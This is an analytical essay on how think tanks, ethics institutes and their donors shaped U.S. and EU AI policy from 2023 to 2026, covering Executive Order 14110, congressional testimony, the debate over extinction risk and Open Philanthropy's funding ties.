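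The reason the cluster limit differs is harder to guess. Alstott suggested starting at about 10,000 advanced chips. To reach the limit of 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a company would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips or roughly 100,000 of the faster H100s. GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips, far too few to reach it. If RAND drafted this provision, someone in the government raised the limit at least tenfold.

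The timing also makes it unlikely that RAND influenced Biden's order through Alstott's testimony. Alstott spoke 41 days before Biden signed the order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and officials must have written much of it before he spoke. More likely, Alstott told the Senate what RAND had already been telling the White House. He might also have known what the White House was planning and asked Congress to go further.

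### Earlier requests from Matheny

Matheny's testimony from the spring and summer is better evidence, because he made his requests earlier and two were very specific. In his April testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. The act gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. Six months later, the executive order used the act for almost the same purpose, but through the Commerce Department.

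In April, Matheny suggested a limit of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. If that means operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, as in the chip export controls, the limit is about 6 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers. By 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he had changed it to 10^26 operations, the figure in the order. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the same figure two weeks later.

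The shared threshold is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Alstott described 10^26 as several times more than any existing model had used, so it was the obvious round number for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one. The Defense Production Act is a more distinctive match, though White House lawyers could have thought of it themselves, because they needed an existing law that let the president compel companies to report. Still, by April Matheny had put the legal basis, what companies should report and an approximate threshold on the public record. This is the clearest case of a group in this field having a usable proposal ready before the government acted.

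His other requests were less successful. Section 4 contains nothing on safety controls built into AI chips, which he had asked the government to research in April and June. In March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) had suggested tracking where high-performance chips go and what their owners use them for, but the order covered only the largest clusters.

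### What else went into the order?

Section 2 of the order names two sources the administration will build on, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022. The Blueprint is about discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge automated decisions. Sections 7 and 8 apply these concerns to policing, welfare benefits, hiring, housing and healthcare, at much greater length than section 4 gives to any single danger. Section 4 also depends on NIST, which had to write the guidelines for red-team tests.

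AI companies had already agreed to some of what section 4 required. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased weights. The order turned part of these promises into a duty to report. Officials who had negotiated the promises did not need a think tank to learn that testing and security mattered, although they may have needed help with thresholds and legal powers.

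Academics had more effect on what came afterwards. Stanford Law School's *Policy Experts from SLS’s RegLab Provide Input to Congress and OMB* describes two letters that law professor Dan Ho helped write to the White House budget office, which was drafting rules for how agencies use AI. In December, he also testified to a House subcommittee about the order and the draft rules.

Sections 2 and 4 of the order, which contain its main safety provisions, don't mention RAND, CSET or GovAI. Counting citations in those sections would therefore give RAND a score of zero, the same as a group that had never contacted the White House. Such a count would mostly measure how formal a document is and whether its writers tend to use footnotes. As evidence of citations, GovAI gives a short list of examples but no total.

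The evidence suggests that RAND helped write section 4 and that the rest of the order came mainly from elsewhere. RAND's part was still substantial, because section 4 contained the order's only new duties for the companies building the most powerful models.

### What CSET and RAND told Congress

Members of Congress heard from these groups throughout 2023. Matheny spoke to the House intelligence committee about AI and synthetic biology in February, according to RAND (2023), and testified at three more hearings by the end of June. In March he testified alongside Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, 2023). In June the House Science Committee heard from him and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, along with an investor, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, and Rumman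 Chowdhury, then at Harvard. The committees plainly wanted a range of opinion, so their invitations are weak evidence of whom they believed.

CSET and RAND asked for different things. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, CSET's Murdick (2023) put most weight on people, asking for AI lessons in schools, more training at community colleges, and a targeted immigration programme for skilled workers. He also wanted reports of AI accidents and more independent auditing. RAND's Matheny gave thresholds, while Murdick listed questions to answer before creating a new agency, including how to pay for it and how to keep large companies from capturing it.

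Murdick also asked whether anyone knew if chip export controls, which former CSET staff had helped design, had slowed China down. He said the government had no comprehensive means of finding out. He was less reliable on China's plans. He told the committee that deploying large language models did not appear to be a high priority there, but Chinese developers now produce the best models whose weights are public.

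The order does direct the State and Homeland Security departments to make it easier for AI experts to get visas. This fits what Murdick called CSET's most consistent finding since 2019. But technology companies and universities had wanted the same thing for years, so CSET deserves at most part of the credit.

Murdick and Alstott testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee in September, along with Gregory Allen of CSIS. The hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows Murdick and Alstott disagreeing about biological weapons. Alstott said that existing AI could already assist people who wanted to start a pandemic. Murdick answered that the information was already very easy to get, so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott was less firm under questioning than in his opening statement. He said RAND was still running an experiment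 to compare teams planning an attack with and without AI, and that he couldn't discuss interim results. Both men supported DNA screening although they disagreed about AI, which is a stronger argument for the policy than either man's testimony alone.

According to the hearing record, Senator Mitt Romney put himself among those more terrified than hopeful about AI in his opening remarks, before any witness spoke. He later told the witnesses that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted this as a sign that Alstott's message had gotten through to him, but his fear seems to predate the testimony.

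His next comments show how little testimony and clear written proposals can achieve in a legislature with nobody to work on them. He said he understood about half of the recommendations, then added that even this might be an overstatement. He thought it unrealistic to expect senators to turn them into a bill, and wanted to put someone in charge who could hire experts. Allen agreed that the government had far too few people who understood AI or biosecurity.

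### Staff in Senate offices and the closed forums

Remco Zwetsloot, formerly of CSET, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service with money from Open Philanthropy. The institute placed fellows in congressional offices. Politico found that each of the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, prepare AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

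Alstott also lobbied less publicly. In an email of 19 April, he said he had shared a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later included licensing in a framework for a bill, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had also publicly urged Congress to adopt it. Licensing was the most ambitious idea these groups promoted in Washington, but Congress did not enact it and the executive order did not include it.

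Schumer's AI Insight Forums are the weakest evidence that Washington drew on these groups. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests over nine sessions between September and December. GovAI says Anton Korinek, an economist who works with it, "testified" about jobs at one session. His statement is dated 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order.

CSET took part on 6 December in a forum on "doomsday scenarios", where every guest could claim to have advised the Senate on catastrophic risk. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) discussed risk from the viewpoint of people who monitor Chinese AI. According to Axios (2023), the other guests included the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for many years. Hodan Omaar of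 the Center for Data Innovation urged senators to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims" (her argument is in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*).

Most participants who spoke to Axios (2023) afterwards found the forums helpful, partly because they met people they would not normally meet. Axios saw no tangible results yet. The main product, the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, followed in May 2024. It credits the forums and three earlier briefings with helping senators understand their choices, but it is a plan for legislation and has no legal force.

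### The EU AI Act

GovAI says that its report on open-sourcing highly capable models "is referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", the private negotiation between the European Parliament, the EU's member governments and the European Commission. It also says that policymakers in the EU and Britain widely shared its survey of experts on good safety practice.

The timing fits, since the report came out in September 2023 and the negotiators reached agreement in December, after a late dispute about general-purpose models. But GovAI does not say which document refers to the report, who wrote that document, or what point the report supported. For its American citations, it links to Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 testimony to the Senate and Samuel Hammond's December testimony to the House, both of which cite *Frontier AI Regulation*. Bengio had just co-written another paper with several of the people who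 wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, so his citation does not show that the work had reached a new audience.

The final act excuses developers from some paperwork if they publish a general-purpose model openly, unless the model poses a systemic risk. This resembles the view in a GovAI report by Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues that openness is usually good but too dangerous for some highly capable models. It is also a compromise that negotiators would reach between governments that wanted to protect open developers and members of Parliament who wanted strict rules. The report may have given one side a useful reference, but the public evidence does not support a stronger claim and is much thinner than the evidence on RAND's role in Washington.

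### What was left by late 2026?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The revocation ended the duty to report training runs and clusters. A December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), described American leadership in AI as a way to promote security and "dominance across many domains".

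Soon after the order, the Biden administration set up a testing body at NIST called the AI Safety Institute. GovAI joined its consortium of outside advisers in January 2024. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the center and $55 million for NIST's wider AI research and measurement, according to Fortune (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers the center underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

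Federal policy on frontier models now rests largely on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence.

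The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. It also describes a shift from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against outside threats. The 2026 order covers models based on what they can do in tests, not how much computing went into them.

Ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department went beyond its text by using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring tests before release. In September 2023, Alstott asked for a power to hold back unsafe models after an independent assessment. The government has since held models back,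 but without the assessment system he proposed.

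## How did the ethics-oriented institutes respond to talk of extinction?

Executive Order 14110 dealt with dangerous models and with biased software in hiring, policing and welfare. AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DAIR specialised in problems of the second kind. They started in the same period as CSET and GovAI and were also funded by foundations, so the same tests of readiness apply to them.

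### What they had ready

The ethics-oriented institutes drew their evidence mostly from systems already in use. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, who later founded DAIR, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men. Auditors can compare a finished product's results across groups of people in this way without knowing how the program works inside, and a regulator can repeat the test.

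Gebru had also written about the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In March 2021 she, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". They warned that large language models pick up prejudice from their training text, use a great deal of energy, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand the text.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had draft amendments to the EU's AI Act ready by April 2022, according to EU Reporter's *‘Globally significant’ AI Act must recognise those affected by AI* (2022). It wanted people affected by AI to have legal rights to complain and take collective action, and civil society to have a say in technical standards. AI Now published a 103-page policy report on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The report's topics include large models, antitrust, the limits of audits, and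 software that manages workers, according to NISO's *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023).

The institutes also had people with government experience. In November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West into what the FTC called an informal AI Strategy Group. All three came from AI Now, where Whittaker had been faculty director and Kak director of global policy, according to ExecutiveGov. Rashida Richardson, formerly AI Now's director of policy research, joined the White House science office that year. By April 2023 Kak and Myers West were running AI Now. They knew the commission's existing powers over false advertising and monopolies, which was useful when Congress was unlikely to pass new laws soon.

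The ethics-oriented institutes also had access to policymakers. The AI Now Institute lists testimony to Congress by Kak in October 2023 and by Myers West in December, and comments to the White House budget office on its AI guidelines. Kak testified about data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose.

The institutes were less prepared for questions about catastrophe. An official who wanted to know whether a new model could help somebody make a virus would have found little in their work, because they had not set out to study that.

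### Two appeals in the spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. It has more than 31,000 signatures.

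The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" among its evidence, and the paper's four named authors objected within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell also told Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute answered that the computing used in training was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above a threshold, though the letter had not given one.

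The Center for AI Safety released the second appeal, a single 22-word sentence, on 30 May. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The statement was easier to sign than the pause letter because it proposed no particular action.

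Critics at the ethics institutes often combined several objections: that the scenarios lacked evidence, and that talk of extinction served large companies, drew attention from present harms, and led to the wrong remedies. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

### Is there evidence for the scenarios?

Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender made the fullest case against the evidence in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that language models produce plausible text but do not understand it and cannot reason. Research that claimed otherwise came largely from the companies, including a 155-page Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. OpenAI would not describe GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not check whether the model had solved a new problem or seen the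 answer before.

This was a fair complaint about the evidence in 2023. It is much weaker now, because AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so the answers cannot have been in their training data. These results make very capable AI much more plausible, but they do not show that such systems would escape control or kill anybody.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked how likely these disasters were and how anyone knew. Supporters of the statement had no good measurement of the risk. They often cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, but the survey only recorded researchers' beliefs, without showing how they could know.

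The better reply is that extinction deserves attention even at low odds, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* defends this principle against a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. The principle justifies studying the risk, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend on it compared with other remote dangers.

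### Did the talk help large companies?

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*). Myers West described how this might work in practice, saying that executives who talk about future superhuman systems "position accountability right out into the future" (AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*). A company can then look responsible without answering for the product it sells today.

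The pause letter does not fit this account well, because the pause would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model. But it might have suited a newcomer such as Elon Musk, who signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. His foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to draft laws for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

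Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. They add that investment could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones, and that many signatories of the May statement had nothing to sell. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is hardly neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. It shows that critics had mostly asserted the causal link between the worry and the investment without demonstrating it.

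The question of motive is harder still because companies could find either side's argument useful. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also dismissed speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Meta was publishing its models' weights and had reason to fear rules based on catastrophic risk.

### Does one worry displace another?

Myers West said the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Hanna and Bender listed harms that had already happened, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, asked in Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction* why a harm should have to be "existential" to matter.

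The organisers of the two appeals denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing the risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute said the challenges were not "mutually exclusive" and that it had supported work on present harms, including the EU's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, quoted in Popular Science, said it would be as reckless to consider only present harms as to ignore them.

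Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across the news items.

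Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It also raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment showed no such effect, but it had no British participants, who had made up half the sample in the second.

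The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can give every risk a high rating but a committee has limited time for hearings. Venkatasubramanian's version of the argument was about this limit. He told Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Congress gets "one shot" at a technology before it stops paying attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

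Buolamwini had warned that talk of extinction would shift money and lawmakers' attention away from present harms, but the evidence from what governments did is mixed. Biden's order gave present harms plenty of space, and she called it "quite comprehensive". In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The Bletchley summit supports the critics better, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms.

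### The $200 million pledge

Displacement of funding is the easiest kind to check, and the grants that foundations announced in 2023 show no sign of it. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three.

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten American philanthropies had pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves the public. The ten included the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Open Society, which had helped to start DAIR, as well as the Omidyar Network and Mozilla. They wanted to protect democracy and rights, improve conditions for workers and hold companies accountable.

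The sum is about twice what CSET had for its first six or seven years. But the foundations set no timetable, so outsiders could not tell how much was new money. The commitment also came almost a year after ChatGPT's release, too late to prepare anyone for the rush of 2023. Alarm about AI may have attracted money to both camps, including the critics who disliked the debate.

Money was still scarce in Europe. Miller's *Annual report 2022* describes the European AI Fund, through which 13 foundations supported civil society groups. The fund extended grants to 16 organisations by six months and added 14 new ones, but Miller called the sector "small and emergent" and its opponents' resources daunting.

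### What they wanted instead

DAIR argued in its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. On this view, licensing advanced models was a poor substitute for liability. Myers West expected companies to treat a licence as a "superficial checkbox exercise" and carry on as before.

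The most timely proposal concerned the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original draft effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Kak, Myers West, Hanna, Gebru and others answered in April 2023 with *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), which 57 other people and organisations signed. As AI Now Institute summarises it, the brief made these points:

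- The law should cover a broad range of models, not only chatbots.
- Companies that build on a model cannot fix all its flaws, because some come from the original developer's data and design.
- Duties should therefore apply from development onwards.
- A developer should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.
- Regulators should not settle on narrow tests while researchers still disagree about how to evaluate these models.

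The final act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The brief was one of many influences, but it came out before the final negotiations, addressed a specific gap and explained how to close it. Judging by published work, it was at least as ready as anything GovAI had for Brussels that spring.

AI Now's September 2023 report on compute treated the chip shortage that interested CSET and GovAI as a problem of monopoly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65 per cent of the cloud market. Start-ups often had to rent computing from companies that sold competing models, and OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud exclusively. AI Now proposed antitrust action, labour policy and limits on data collection, and warned that public subsidies for chip factories could strengthen the dominant firms.

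AI Now wanted to break up the concentration of cloud computing in a few companies. This conflicted with proposals such as Egan and Heim's, in which cloud companies would check their largest customers. The concentration made computing power convenient to regulate, because a government can supervise three cloud companies much more easily than thirty.

In July 2023, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute responded to the government's March white paper with 18 recommendations. It pointed out that no regulator fully covered AI in areas such as recruitment, and that principles without legal force would leave many people unprotected. It wanted regulators to have a legal duty to consider the principles, and suggested an ombudsman for people harmed by AI. It also wanted developers of the largest models to report to the government, as did several GovAI researchers at the time.

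### Who was in the room

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Rishi Sunak to protest about its guest list and agenda. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group organised the letter. They said the summit gave too much room to large technology companies and marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most.

The ethics institutes fared better than this complaint suggests. The government invited the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, and Kak spoke on the second day. The complaint was stronger on behalf of trade unions and people harmed by automated decisions. A separate letter, which Gebru signed, made a similar point about the press. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* quotes the letter's charge that technology executives and their publicists had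 defined coverage of AI's risks "for far too long".

### Agreement in 2023, and since

The camps disagreed less about policy than their language suggested. The pause letter's proposals for governments overlap a good deal with what the ethics institutes and their allies wanted:

| Proposal | Pause letter | Ethics institutes and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits and certification | Yes, if civil society has a say and the checks are not superficial |
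| Liability | For harm caused by AI | Developers cannot sign it away |
| Marking synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Rules during development | Shared safety protocols | Legal duties from the start |
| Halt to larger models | At least six months | Not a demand |
| Antitrust action | Not mentioned | Central for AI Now |

Some researchers had tried to connect the two sets of concerns before ChatGPT was released. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argued that the social and political damage from existing systems could make other catastrophes more likely. In October 2023 Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, and the Future of Life Institute told members of Congress in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* that AI governance was "not zero-sum". They still favoured licences, which AI Now distrusted, but wanted them to cover risky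 uses of narrow AI as well as the most capable models.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a much stronger demand than a six-month pause. It has also taken up subjects that its critics accused it of neglecting. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps, and its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* that month warned about power in "unaccountable institutions".

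AI Now has kept its focus on corporate power. Its report *Artificial Power* treats the race for superhuman AI as a way for a few companies to gain more control. In May 2025 Kak testified against a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, according to AI Now's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*. Groups worried about catastrophe also opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

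Digital Watch's *Town Hall* describes a later panel at which Whittaker appeared with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The panellists were sceptical of the industry's claims, and Whittaker explained in detail how AI agents can compromise security. Hanna and Bender have changed their position less, and their 2025 book *The AI Con* still treats predictions of doom as another form of hype.

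## Did the donors shape the advice?

The ethics institutes accused AI companies of using talk of extinction for their own ends. Other critics, in the press and in Congress, criticized Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for much of the research on extreme risks. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic, so these critics suspected him of buying influence over the rules for his own investment. They documented the money and personal ties well, but it is much harder to establish whether either changed the advice governments received.

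### The money and the ties

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. That year Open Philanthropy, which already provided nearly all of CSET's money, recommended another $46.92 million for it. Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and other CSET staff moved to the White House, where some of them worked on restricting chip sales to China. In 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration urging it to keep such restrictions.

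In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in two gifts and let Matheny, by then RAND's president, decide how to spend them. According to Open Philanthropy, he used the April gift of $5.5 million to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists RAND's graduate school and a new research centre on China among the uses of the October gift of $10.5 million. Later gifts bring the total to at least $32 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records one of these, $2.5 million in May 2025.

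Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, recommended both 2023 gifts to RAND. He was a director of Anthropic until May 2024, when he left to focus on Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. In September 2023 Anthropic named Matheny as one of five trustees of a new body that would choose a majority of the company's directors within four years. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". In October 2023, while Muehlhauser was a director and Matheny a trustee, Muehlhauser recommended a $10.5 million gift for Matheny to spend at RAND. That same month, President Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped to draft.

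Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have also funded the organisations of at least two of the other original trustees. These are the Alignment Research Center and the development charity Evidence Action. The couple have given Evidence Action $200 million, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025).

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving the foundation partly to end confusion about his role in its grants, especially given his marriage. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic later hired him. Carlsmith announced his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in late 2025, after nearly seven years at the foundation.

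### Politico, Ted Cruz and the Washington Examiner

A Politico article brought many of these ties to wide attention in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the article's main concern as Open Philanthropy's network steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner. Politico focused on the Horizon fellowship, which Open Philanthropy had helped start with $2.9 million. The fellowship had placed more than a dozen people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, including one who came straight from OpenAI. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

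A week after Politico's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in Washington within months. Most had links to effective altruism.

Senator Ted Cruz raised the subject in letters to four federal agencies in July 2024. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked how agencies had completed so many of the tasks in Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He suspected they had borrowed staff from outside organisations. He accused Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, of paying for such staff, and concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

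Cruz's best point was that the National Science Foundation had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 people on such loans without disclosing which organisations they came from or what they would work on. Congress could not check for conflicts of interest without that information.

He was less careful about who was connected to whom. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He cited Tasha McCauley, who had an adjunct post at RAND, as a link to OpenAI. But she had helped dismiss OpenAI's chief executive and then lost her board seat, so she is an odd example of the company's influence.

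Cruz also described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, nine months after he had left. According to the company's explanation, which appears in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Matheny resigned in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. So he was still a trustee when Biden signed the order. Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might have little power because stockholders could apparently overrule it, but even a trustee with little power can have a conflict of interest.

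In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists GovAI's British leadership, its work with the UK's AI Safety Institute and its lobbying in Washington. It also notes that a draft NIST guide cited GovAI several times. GovAI had tried to influence American policy, but its largest known donor was American. In July Cruz had warned that billionaires and technology companies were influencing AI policy, and in November he warned about European governments. GovAI's advice was consistent with both theories, which is a reason to be wary of concluding that a backer controls a think tank because the two agree.

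In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on records it had obtained of Buchanan's temporary assignment from CSET to the White House, alongside Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. The records weaken the claim that Moskovitz was paying for White House staff, at least in Buchanan's case, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary and benefits.

### How they answered

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico that rules for frontier models would impose special costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help start-ups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, replied that limits on who could work on risky AI would favour the companies already in the lead. They were probably thinking of different competitors, since rules that apply only above a threshold would spare small developers but still cover a company about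 to catch up with Anthropic.

CSET relies on its procedures to keep donors from shaping its advice. Under its *Funding Policy*, the centre chooses what to study based on policymakers' questions and its staff's own ideas. Employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET can take them off a project. These rules address researchers' private interests but do less about dependence on one donor, since everyone at CSET knows that Open Philanthropy is the only donor in its top category, for gifts of $10 million or more.

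RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). His statement doesn't address who paid for the research. RAND's other income is a better defence. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists many federal agencies, so RAND could survive the loss of Open Philanthropy's money far more easily than CSET could.

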